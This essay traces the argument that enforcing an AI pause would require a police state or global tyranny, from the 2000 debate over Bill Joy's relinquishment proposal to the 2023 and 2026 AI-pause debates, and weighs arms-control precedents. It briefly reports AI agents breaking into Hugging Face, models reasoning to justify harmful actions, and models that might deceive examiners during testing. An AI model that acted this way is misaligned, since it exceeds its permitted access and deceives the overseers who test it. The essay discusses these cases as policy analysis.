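Gilder and Vigilante worried about how many people the state would have to watch. Critics of AI pauses worry more about how much power the enforcer would gain, even if it watched only a few companies. This central-power premise hardly appeared in 2000. Vernor Vinge's remark about "nonrelinquished enforcement" came closest to it.

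The export-control adviser argued most clearly that whoever controlled the world's compute would hold great power, both because compute is so important and because the controls would have to be severe. Such an authority could presumably ruin an opponent's business by cutting off its computing, without putting a camera in anyone's home. The adviser thought the danger especially great while democracies were weakening, because politicians could then more easily use the controls to stay in power permanently. The adviser still considered some export restrictions and checks on chip buyers justifiable.

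One reader of the adviser's essay went further, arguing that an AI treaty would have to be stronger than the nuclear one, which had failed to stop North Korea. Its enforcer would have to suppress any opposition, be able to win nuclear wars against larger opponents, and use AI to process what its sensors collected. The result would be a single world authority that relied on advanced AI to stop everyone else from having it, much as Vinge seems to have feared. The adviser broadly agreed.

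Barnett was more concerned with lasting damage to society. He borrowed a scenario from Bostrom's earlier work in which citizens must wear cameras and microphones, and argued that the distrust and corruption caused by such a regime might outlast the pause. He noted that East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, decades after reunification. He also thought that a stable world government might come to see technological stagnation as natural and never allow AI, though he did not consider this particularly plausible.

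Belrose thought the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny". She said she had no time to argue for this and referred readers to Barnett and another participant in the debate.

Supporters of a pause often answer the dispersion premise by pointing out that AI training needs scarce hardware, so governments need not watch everybody. This reply does not answer the central-power premise and may even strengthen it, because controlling a scarce and vital resource gives a government more power than controlling a plentiful one.

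This move already appears in an early political version of the objection. In *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a writer for the newsletter From the New World attacked a July 2023 paper on AI regulation. He conceded that rules for AI and hardware companies at least leave normal users alone, but feared that regulators would take over the companies and use them to censor or attack individuals. The article does not fully support its title. The writer reached his conclusion by treating the problems the paper was meant to solve, such as the spread of dangerous models, as other names for freedom.

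One way to limit an enforcer's power is to divide it. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause proposes that China and the United States monitor each other's data centres, and claims that this would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring. Neither government would then control the world's compute, which greatly weakens the central-power premise. But other countries could still develop AI, and the two governments might end up policing them together.

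A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper pointed out that controls on nuclear material and on chemical and biological weapons had not led to global totalitarianism, and thought that large data centres were currently no harder to control. The adviser would answer that tight controls on chips, unlike controls on uranium, cannot leave ordinary users alone. Even if the commenter is right about today's data centres, Barnett's argument is about what enforcement would require after decades of falling training costs.

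### Weighing tyranny against extinction

These writers use "existential risk" to mean a threat either to humanity's survival or to most of what it could become. Belrose counted permanent global tyranny as one. The adviser thought a future under such tyranny might be worse than no future at all, since it could contain vast suffering. Joy could tell his critics that survival is worth a great loss of privacy, but that reply does not work against someone who thinks enforcing a ban could itself destroy humanity's future.

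Suppose a pause lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *a* and raises the probability of permanent tyranny by *t*, and the tyranny would be *v* times as bad as the catastrophe. If these two dangers are all that matter, the pause is worth having when *a* is greater than *t* × *v*. If both outcomes are equally bad, *v* is 1 and *a* only has to be greater than *t*.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Barnett, thought *t* was very small. He found it hard to imagine Western countries accepting that degree of surveillance, and expected people and states to give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population lives in closed autocracies, and that Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China had been enormously influential. He also cited Bostrom's observation that political organisation had grown from bands of hunter-gatherers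 to nation states and international institutions. His examples show that oppressive national governments are common, but they are weak evidence about a global one, which has never existed, and even weaker evidence that an AI pause would create one.

Barnett also argued that it did not matter whether readers took his essay to show that an indefinite pause was infeasible or terrible, because either is a reason not to campaign for one. That is true, but the two reasons cannot both apply in full to the same case. If governments abandon a pause when it becomes too oppressive, the policy fails but does not produce a police state. Stein-Perlman could therefore accept that an indefinite pause would require totalitarianism and still expect little harm from campaigning for one.

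The two men also disagreed about *a*. Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he thought the arguments for such a catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real systems behave. He noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand and follow most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult.

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models were involved in separate incidents. James Czerniawski, who opposes a slowdown, acknowledged in The Blaze (2026) that Anthropic had found reckless behaviour by its models and reasoning that favoured justifying harmful actions. He concluded that companies should keep building but isolate and monitor their systems better. It would now be hard to claim that worry about an AI catastrophe rests on abstract reasoning alone, though the incidents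 do not show that one is near.

### Where Bostrom put the danger in 2026

Bostrom mentions the totalitarian danger in his 2026 paper, but his case for developing superintelligence fairly soon does not depend on it. He asks which timing would be best for people alive now, leaving future generations aside. In his simplest model, these people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep their risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

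In his later models, researchers can make AI safer over time. Under many settings, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. These results depend mainly on the deaths that a delay would cause, as did Max More's objection to Joy.

Bostrom then listed 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The tenth, stated in two short sentences, is that enforcing a pause could create a strong control apparatus and shift the future in a more totalitarian direction. Other items include work moving to less scrupulous developers, military control of AI, economic recession, an overhang, and a brief pause hardening into a permanent ban. Bostrom did not rank the items, but he gave no argument for the tenth and left it out when he summarised the ways a pause could go wrong in his conclusion.

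Bostrom argued that a leading developer that slows down voluntarily needs no enforcement regime, while a moratorium imposed by one government increases the risk of a self-coup, in which leaders already in office seize more power than the law allows. An international prohibition might reduce that risk, but its enforcement could eventually lead towards "some sort of global totalitarian system". Without tight enforcement, he expected development to continue in secret programmes and in the least cooperative countries.

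Bostrom's method partly explains why tyranny matters so little to the result. Suppose that never launching superintelligence also meant living under an oppressive regime that made people's remaining 40 years half as good. In his simplest model, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise only from about 97% to 98.6%, because 40 years count for little beside 1,400. Permanent tyranny is so bad largely because of the generations who would be born into it, and Bostrom left them out. In an introductory note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that a full judgement would have to consider other important factors. Including future generations would give more weight to tyranny, but also to extinction.

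The commenter who raised nuclear controls called most of the items on Bostrom's list strawmen, partly because several describe a pause that has failed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objected to the paper as a whole and called the accelerationism he saw in it abhorrent.

### The political version of 2026

The objection reached a wider public in the summer of 2026, after AI company employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Opinion writers also criticized Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown that September, but they wrote much more about sovereignty, China and regulatory capture than about surveillance.

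The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* accused the employees of wanting an international committee to take over the US government's authority. Czerniawski feared that a multinational regime would bring foreign speech restrictions into America, and cited the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Such censorship could happen without anyone inspecting a data centre. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI instead used sovereignty to argue for a ban, saying that swarms of superintelligent AI systems could overpower governments and so undermine every nation's sovereignty.

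Critics who cite China argue that only America would slow down. The Dossier's writer compared an AI agreement to the Paris climate accord, under which, in the writer's telling, the United States made immediate sacrifices while China let its emissions grow. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* pointed out that four more countries had acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty, and predicted that a similar treaty would not restrain AI either. More had also cited the spread of nuclear weapons against Joy. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* disputed the related objection that China and the United States fear falling behind each other too much to sustain a pause. Each of these objections is that a pause would fail, and if it would fail because of cheating, the obvious remedy is more inspection.

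Regulatory capture means that companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. The Dossier expected established AI companies to end up with safeguards that they could meet and their competitors could not. Czerniawski made a similar point about the cost of complying with regulations. Gabriela Ramos shared the suspicion but drew the opposite conclusion, that governments should do more. In The Tribune she warned that the companies might have too much influence over the standards body that Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, was trying to set up. She also asked whether American competition law would allow rivals to agree on a slower pace. Someone can therefore fear capture without fearing a police state, and may even want a stronger state because of it.

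Surveillance hardly comes up in these articles. Czerniawski did not mention it, although he objected to "unelected experts" deciding which technologies Americans may build. The Dossier came closest when it predicted that the committee's members would decide the permitted rate of progress "like Soviet commissars". This is a brief version of the central-power premise, in which the members' wide discretion would make them dangerous even if they watched few people.

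The same writer called a pacing agreement with China "unverifiable by its nature". More had also combined two complaints in 2000, when he predicted that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail. Both of his complaints follow from the dispersion premise. The Dossier's complaints concern different countries. In its account, Americans would obey the committee, but China would escape it because inspectors could not work freely in an authoritarian country. Both complaints could be true, but neither implies that a government would have to watch ordinary people. If inspectors gained access to Chinese data centres, the complaint about China would be much weaker, but the one about the committee's power would remain.

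Belrose had joined the two complaints more carefully in 2023. She called her opposition to a pause disjunctive, meaning that either complaint was enough by itself. She thought that governments would probably never achieve an effective global pause, and that if they did, the power needed to enforce it would make tyranny more likely. Critics of More could ask why a ban that fails should end in a police state. Belrose avoids that question because she sees a greater risk of tyranny only if the pause works. Supporters of a pause have to answer both complaints, and the stricter the enforcement they propose, the harder it is to show that the enforcers will not become tyrants.

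## Who carried the argument over, and who changed sides

Nora Belrose's two objections to an AI pause are similar to the two that Max More made to relinquishment in 2000, but the similarity does not show that she got them from him. Anyone who asks how governments would enforce a worldwide ban can conclude independently that it would require a police state. A person who made the argument in both debates, or a later writer who cited an earlier one, would be better evidence that it carried over. Shared membership of an organisation shows only that the later writer had a chance to hear the argument.

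Many of the people involved had that chance. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More were all very active around 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, where transhumanists discussed future technologies. The economist Robin Hanson belonged to the same circle in the 1990s. Nick Bostrom was probably reading the list in April 2001, since Yudkowsky asked him a question there.

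### Max More

More made the charge of authoritarian control in 2000 and was still writing about AI some 25 years later, so he is the person most likely to have carried it into the debate over AI pauses. In 2023, though, he was mostly arguing about other things.

In 2023 More published an essay called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". It listed eight conditions, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, that would all have to hold before AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, the AI would have to be uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If each condition had a 50% probability, multiplying the eight together would give about 0.4%. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied on 23 June that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, so people should add the probabilities of the different failures. He also thought More had overlooked the option of developing AI slowly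 and responsibly, instead of either stopping it or rushing ahead.

More answered in a comment three days later. He admitted that he had been uneasy about the multiplication, and agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. He denied wanting to rush. He wanted the law to hold makers and users of AI liable for the harm they cause, and he said that several of his proposals would slow development compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central "Department of AI", arguing that agencies follow their own incentives and that the industries they regulate tend to capture them, and gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example. Neither his comment nor Wood's post mentions totalitarianism. More may have left out that old charge because a domestic agency that licenses companies has much less reach than a worldwide ban.

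Barnett used American nuclear power as an example of excessive regulation less than three months after More did. He could have taken it from More, but critics of regulation cite the nuclear industry so often that the shared example isn't evidence that he did.

By 2025 More was writing about why AI might advance slowly without anyone's intervention. In "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", published on 22 June that year, he said he expected economic, social, organisational and psychological obstacles to turn a sudden explosion of machine intelligence into a more gradual surge. In *A conversation with Max More*, Giulio Prisco, a friend from the Extropians list, reports that More was sceptical that today's language models would lead to superintelligence, and said that regulation and culture often slow the adoption of new technology. If More is right, a ban is less urgent, however governments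 might enforce it.

The old objection to bans seems to have returned in January 2026, when More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Vita-More debated AI online. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, presented Yudkowsky as the advocate of a global halt and More as the advocate of his proactionary principle, which holds that people should presume in favour of innovation and then choose reasonable precautions. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), More warned of a "global authoritarian regime" and argued that preventing AI development would require so much top-down control that the control itself would be an existential threat to human freedom.

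More may be the clearest case of one person making the surveillance objection to both relinquishment and AI pauses, but the evidence is weak. It comes from an unsigned, apparently machine-made summary of a debate, which does not quote his remark directly. A longtime transhumanist who reviewed the same debate for Mindplex did not mention the remark, though he did report that participants preferred a "technological immune system" to "total control". If the summary is accurate, More had also strengthened the objection since 2000 by putting the loss of freedom on the same scale as human extinction.

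### Kurzweil and Joy

Ray Kurzweil did not sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. He thought the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical, and warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that refused. He believed that narrower measures could address the signatories' worries without holding back medicine, education and energy research. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he still opposed broad relinquishment, largely because he thought delay prolongs suffering.

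Kurzweil had made much the same objections to Joy in October 2000. His response to the letter did not include the charge of totalitarianism that he added in 2001 and repeated in 2005, which would hardly have fitted a request for a six-month pause. He also recorded an interview to introduce the 2026 debate, but the remark that Mindplex picked out was about whether people will come to treat AI as conscious. Kurzweil clearly opposed both relinquishment and an AI pause, but he is a poor example of someone who carried the surveillance objection from one to the other.

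Joy has published little, if anything, about AI pauses since 2023. The public record doesn't show whether he wants a cap on computing hardware, or whether he thinks one would address his critics' objections.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for an enforced worldwide moratorium on large training runs, had earlier opposed Joy. While working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), he wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which set out how to build AI that would stay benevolent and devoted a section to explaining why relinquishment could not work.

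He argued that a ban on human cloning succeeds if it keeps cloning rare, but a ban on AI or nanotechnology, which he called catalytic, succeeds only if nobody ever develops the technology. He saw no way to achieve that. He objected to Joy's repeated statement that "we" must relinquish these technologies, because humanity was not united enough to act as a "we". If it were, he argued, ending world hunger would be much easier. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would meanwhile keep getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of disobedient nations, then disobedient factions, and then "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who proposed stopping the progress of computers should first get rid of all nuclear weapons as a test case.

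Here Yudkowsky forecast what the dispersion premise claims, 22 years before Barnett made the same forecast in arguing against AI pauses. Yudkowsky also anticipated Barnett's worry about an overhang, since he expected a ban to slow AI research much more than it slowed growth in computing power. Barnett thought that stopping the hacker might take a police state, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that the hacker would succeed. Yudkowsky thought an attempted ban would do harm by ending open discussion of AI safety and driving projects out of public view, but he did not say it would lead to tyranny.

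Yudkowsky came nearest to that worry when he wrote of regulation that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends not to work well as a social process. His main objection was that nobody could verify compliance. An inspector could check whether a nanomachine had encrypted its own blueprint, as the Foresight Institute's guidelines recommended, but not whether programmers had been honest with themselves about an AI's goals. In May 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained that this analysis failed to recognise how important politics would be in making AI safe. Yudkowsky responded on two mailing lists in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003).

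Eugene Leitl had already called for delaying AI on the Extropians list in April 2001, writing that Joy was "right on the money" and that researchers should wait until they were ready. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, answered with a hypothetical calculation. He supposed that going ahead with AI carried a 20% risk of extinction, while trying to relinquish it had a 1% chance of removing the risk and a 99% chance of failing. If the attempt failed, a rogue group would build the technology in secret, with a 60% risk of extinction. The attempt would therefore carry a total risk of 0.99 × 60%, or about 59%, almost three times the risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky thought Joy preferred the attempt because Joy could not bear to accept any existential risk as necessary.

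Yudkowsky's figures were only illustrations, but someone could change sides using the same calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a ban succeeds. With his figures, trying is the better choice only when (1 − *p*) × 60% is less than 20%, so *p* has to be above two thirds. But if AI will almost certainly kill everyone, whoever builds it, a failed ban makes things hardly any worse, and even a small *p* justifies trying. By 2023 Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to be that deadly. He wrote in TIME that he had not signed the six-month letter partly because it understated the danger.

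His stated reasons for the change mostly concern that danger. In 2001 he expected researchers to design an AI whose goals they understood. According to Mindplex, he now considers that project a failure because developers switched to "black boxes", systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Stellar Moments adds that watching people handle these systems made him more pessimistic even about AI with a transparent design.

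None of this explains why he came to think that governments could enforce a ban, though he had softened on that point before 2023. By 2008 he was writing that a strategy that needs majority support can sometimes work if its supporters have decades to build a movement. A cap on computing hardware also meets one of his old objections, because inspectors would not have to judge whether an AI is benevolent.

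In the 2026 debate he also named two governments where Joy had said "we". When Vita-More asked what he would do about countries that ignored an agreement, he described the United States and China bombing North Korean data centres with conventional weapons because they feared AI more than nuclear weapons. Mindplex reports that he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. Bombing might stop a disobedient nation, the first item on his 2001 list, but it would not help much against the hacker in the basement. According to Stellar Moments, Sandberg raised a related difficulty. He said that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, and so harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which require huge enrichment plants.

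Yudkowsky changed sides on whether a ban is possible and worth attempting. His 2001 objections did not include the risk of a police state, so he had no surveillance objection to retract.

### Bostrom in 2002 and McGinnis in 2010

Yudkowsky asked Bostrom on the Extropians list whether his paper on existential risks was out yet. The paper appeared in March 2002 and contains most of the elements that critics later combined into the case against AI pauses.

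Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential in a world with many independent powers and fairly little surveillance. A ban could hardly prevent every violation if the technology needed neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the wild. His wording leaves open that a ban might hold if there were much more surveillance, or if the technology depended on something scarce. Those who expect an AI ban to end in a police state have in effect taken up the first possibility, and supporters of limits on computing hardware the second.

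He also counted lasting tyranny as an existential risk, and described two ways it might arise. A religious or ecological movement opposed to technology might come to rule the world, secure its power through surveillance or mind control, and then end technological progress for good. Or a small group might control the first superintelligence and impose its own values permanently. Barnett and Belrose fear a different route, in which frightened governments set out to enforce a ban and become tyrannical by doing so.

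In *Accelerating AI*, John McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the case against Joy specifically to AI that matches the full range of human abilities. He argued that if the United States alone gave up AI, it would only encourage rogue nations to develop it. A worldwide agreement would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament and be harder to verify, he wrote, because making a nuclear bomb involves few technologies and takes substantial infrastructure. AI could be developed in many ways, some not yet discovered, and people could do the research "in a garage" or at institutions no richer than colleges.

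McGinnis was just as doubtful about the Hippocratic oath that Joy had proposed for scientists. He argued that many would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's fears, that governments would not let military researchers keep it, and that private industry would pay others well to break it. Even a scientist who meant to keep the oath could not easily tell which discoveries would eventually advance AI. McGinnis concluded that a government would find it hard to enforce a ban on its own residents, let alone on the world, and recommended that the United States fund research into friendly AI instead.

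McGinnis's article is a documented link between the periods. It discusses Joy by name, and a footnote cites Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for the view that relinquishment is infeasible. McGinnis was thus repeating Yudkowsky's argument that a ban would fail, 13 years before Yudkowsky demanded a worldwide halt. McGinnis did not predict a police state. Kurzweil had done so in *The Singularity Is Near*, but McGinnis cited that book for forecasts about computing. He cited a book by Glenn Reynolds, another of Joy's critics, only on life extension. He also limited his claim to "current levels of technology", which was sensible because the most capable AI systems now come from data centres far beyond a college's budget.

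### Whom the later critics cite

Barnett took his picture of a police state from Bostrom's later work, not from More, Kurzweil, or Gilder and Vigilante. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, cited Barnett on the risk of permanent tyranny. Bostrom had moved in the same circles as Joy's transhumanist critics, but the citations don't show whether he heard the objection there in 2000 or worked it out for himself, and either is possible.

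Max More would once have considered this poor scholarship. He began his reply to Joy, which the Extropy Institute first published, by complaining that Joy had evidently not read earlier work on the subject, as scientists are expected to do.

In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the July 2023 issue of *Reason*, Bailey (2023) collected failed predictions of doom to show that fears about AI deserve little trust. He included Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against human survival to the end of the century, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected hundreds of millions to starve in the 1970s. He did not include Joy, although *Reason* had covered Joy's essay when it came out and Joy's warning about intelligent machines was much closer to the subject. Perhaps Bailey had forgotten him, or perhaps Joy was no use as an example because he had predicted machines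 with roughly human-level computing power for 2030, which was still in the future.

Bailey did not revive the surveillance objection either. He quoted Yudkowsky's line about destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike but did not comment on the force it would involve. He objected instead that the pause letter demanded nearly perfect foresight, whereas people learn about new technologies by trial and error. He quoted Hanson in support, who had argued in the magazine's May issue that it was too early to design controls for failures nobody yet understood.

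The opinion writers of 2026 took their precedents from climate and nuclear treaties and foreign speech laws, and none appealed to Joy or his critics. They could argue from the known results of those treaties and laws, but nobody had ever put relinquishment into practice.

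## Replies made in both debates

Both Joy and later supporters of AI pauses answered the surveillance objection by pointing to governments' bans on several kinds of weapons. Two other replies also appear in both debates. One is to forbid much less, so that fewer people need to be watched. The other is to argue that a world without limits would need heavy surveillance too. Joy's critics developed much of both replies while explaining what they would do instead of relinquishment.

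### Forbidding less

Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which gives up specific dangerous designs and keeps the rest of the field. He took his main example from guidelines by the Foresight Institute. Drexler had discussed safeguards for self-copying machines in *Engines of Creation*, and the institute's members kept returning to the subject in the 1990s, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). In February 1999 a workshop in Monterey, California, produced draft rules. The participants included Drexler and Glenn Reynolds, who would soon argue against Joy.

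The June 2000 version stated that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the other rules concerned how to build machines that met this requirement. A machine might need an artificial "vitamin" that exists nowhere in nature, stop working on a set date, or encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. Kurzweil also mentioned a ban on machines that carry the instructions for copying themselves. They would instead have to get the instructions from a secure central server, a design that Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture. Kurzweil admitted that this design could not work for living organisms.

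Joy was not hostile to this. The institute invited him to discuss the draft in May 2000, the month after his essay appeared, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

The guidelines impose few restrictions because, according to the institute, nanotechnology doesn't need the machine they forbid, the autonomous replicator. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defined this as a device that contains both the machinery to build a copy of itself and the instructions for doing so. He argued that factories of specialised tiny machines could make whatever people wanted from nanotechnology without any such replicators. A machine removed from one of these factories would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar analysis, according to which gray goo would need five capabilities in one small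 package, including mobility, a protective shell and a complete set of blueprints. It is hard to see why a manufacturer would want that combination.

If this is right, the inseparability premise is false for nanotechnology designs. It holds up better in biology, where a vaccine researcher may need the dangerous organism itself. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, pointed out that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also hold back vaccines against them (Hughes 2007, in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*).

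The institute wanted developers to adopt the rules voluntarily at first. Its model was the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed without being required to, and which the agency gradually relaxed. Later versions of the nanotechnology rules might become law, with certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties. The institute also wanted to restrict the means of molecular manufacturing to people who had accepted the rules, and to make it harder for those who refused to get technology and reach markets. Supporters of AI pauses now propose something similar when they call for export controls on chips.

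A narrower ban requires people to give up less, but just as many people could break it. The Foresight Institute declined to endorse a treaty partly because a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. Its own guidelines have the same problem, since a wild replicator is equally dangerous whether its maker ignored a treaty or a professional code. Jacobstein accepted that a determined group of terrorists might build one, with considerable difficulty, and therefore wanted monitoring and an "immune system" as well.

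Michael Dertouzos, the computer scientist who also debated Kurzweil, doubted that anyone could choose what to forbid. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his remark that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to make such judgements in advance. This is a good objection to banning a whole field, but it is weaker against a ban on wild replicators, because nobody has to predict nanotechnology's net effect to see that such a machine would be dangerous.

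After 2023 the people who wanted a ban made the narrow proposal themselves. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarised the online debate that included Barnett and Belrose, and found some agreement on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses for existing ones would stay legal or go through a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. David Manheim favoured such a regulator and wanted it to approve small systems quickly and test new frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking computers or spreading copies of themselves.

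In 2000 Kurzweil offered a narrow ban as a moderate alternative to Joy's proposal. By 2023 supporters of a pause were the ones making the moderate proposal, and critics such as Barnett replied that it would not stay moderate. This changed probably partly because Joy was writing about machines nobody had built, whereas supporters of a pause could point to an existing model and ask that nobody build anything more powerful.

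A limit on training runs also deals with the inseparability premise differently. The Foresight guidelines reject the premise, because they assume that engineers can tell a dangerous design from a useful one. Supporters of a training limit can accept that nobody can separate the good uses of a very large model from the bad ones, and give up both. Their argument requires only that smaller models be useful and not too dangerous. Kurzweil's expectation that a ban would spread to nearly all technology does not apply to a ban defined by size, because a government can stop at the chosen size even if good and bad uses are inseparable above it.

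The AI proposal would require companies to give up more than Kurzweil's version, though. A nanotechnology company loses almost nothing by giving up replicators that can copy themselves in the wild, but the largest models are the ones AI companies most want to build. Kurzweil's warning of economic suicide therefore applies more strongly to the AI proposal than to his own. Companies and governments would also have a stronger motive to cheat, so somebody would have to watch them more closely.

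Size is also only a stand-in for danger. In the passage that Alexander quoted, Belrose expected legal laboratories to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by training one that had fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. She also expected illegal laboratories to work inside the pausing countries on hardware rented elsewhere. A rule against wild replicators avoids the definitional loophole because it is defined by the dangerous ability itself. However, inspectors can check compliance with a training limit by monitoring a scarce kind of chip, although governments may have to keep lowering the limit as training gets cheaper.

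Some supporters of a pause did not think a narrow ban was enough. Alexander explained that someone who expects a model to deceive its examiners, or to do harm while being tested, may see a total stop as the only option. For that person, a narrow ban does not answer the surveillance objection, because it would leave the danger in place.

### Arms control without tyranny

Joy's favourite precedent was America's decision to stop developing biological weapons. By Joy's account, these weapons would take enormous effort to create but could then be easily copied and fall into the hands of rogue nations or terrorists, so the United States would be safer without them. This reasoning fits genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) well, since it depends on how easily others can copy the result. The decision also took no freedom from ordinary Americans, because the government was closing its own weapons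 programme, but it could not make other countries close theirs.

More than 180 countries have joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors to catch members that cheat. The Soviet Union ran a huge illegal programme, and according to Hughes, several other members also expanded theirs in secret. This record is strong evidence against the convention's effectiveness. It also bears on the surveillance objection, because the Soviet government watched its own citizens closely and its secrecy helped to hide the work. A police state at home evidently does not make a country keep an international ban. The convention needed a way for outsiders to inspect governments.

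In the 1990s, negotiators began work on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have allowed spot inspections of biodefence facilities. The Bush administration rejected it in 2001 to protect companies' proprietary information and the secrecy of American biodefence research. The United States remained a member of the convention, contrary to Hughes's claim that it withdrew. Developing countries had also made the talks harder by insisting that the agreement help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful purposes.

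Joy had expected privacy and companies' trade secrets to hinder verification. In 2001, concern about protecting the secrets of companies and a government was enough to stop it, and the question of searching people's homes never arose. The episode counts against both Joy's hope that new intellectual property protections would make inspection acceptable and the expectation that frightened governments would accept any amount of intrusion. The United States refused that summer, before the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, and did not reverse its position after them.

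The 1993 convention on chemical weapons gives Joy's side a better case. About 190 countries belong to it. Its inspectors visit declared sites, including commercial chemical plants, and a member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection at short notice. By 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. But inspectors have worked in an ordinary civilian industry for decades under the convention, and no one considers Germany or Japan a police state because of it. That is probably the most useful fact in the record for judging the surveillance objection, since chemicals, like GNR, have both peaceful and military uses.

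Both sides have cited the nuclear record more than any other since 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites. Since the non-proliferation treaty came into force in 1970, governments have increasingly asked the agency to investigate suspected weapons programmes as well. About 190 countries belong to the treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers. Four other countries have acquired the bomb: India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined but later left. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom partly credited treaties and other efforts against proliferation with keeping the total at nine. He added that no terrorist group or other non-state actor is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

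The Washington Free Beacon argued in 2026 that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of America's allies did without them because they trusted the United States to defend them, Israel built its own while American support was uncertain, and South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering because they too are unsure of that support. The article was a reply to Sebastian Mallaby, who had called in Foreign Affairs for an AI equivalent of the treaty. If the Free Beacon is right, an AI treaty would need a substitute for American security guarantees, and it is not obvious what a government could offer a country in exchange for giving up advanced AI. This objection is that a treaty would fail, which is separate from the objection that it would lead to tyranny.

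Nuclear inspections have hardly affected the freedom of people outside the industry, but Hughes thought the United Nations' inability to make Iraq cooperate with inspectors had contributed to the Bush administration's reasons for invading in 2003. For anyone who wants to enforce an AI ban against unwilling countries, as Yudkowsky does, wars like that one are probably a more serious concern than police informers at home.

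Joy's remaining case was a plan that never took effect. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Robert Oppenheimer helped to write after the Second World War, proposed that countries hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the report had found a way to prevent a secret arms race without "armed world government". The report led to the Baruch Plan of June 1946, which the United Nations never adopted. Rhodes suggested that Bernard Baruch had doomed the plan by adding conventional sanctions, though Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Because the proposal was never tried, it provides no evidence about whether it would have worked. One body would have done the dangerous work while everyone else stopped, which would have left fewer people to watch, but the central-power premise would have applied in full.

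Participants in the 2023 debate drew opposite lessons from this history. Gerald Monroe thought the spread of nuclear weapons showed that an AI pause was impossible. David Manheim replied that some arms limitation treaties had worked and that more countries would have built the bomb without them. He also cited the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. Belrose expected a pause either to fail or to make tyranny more likely. Manheim answered that most treaties do some good and that none has yet led to global tyranny. He later conceded to Monroe that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued.

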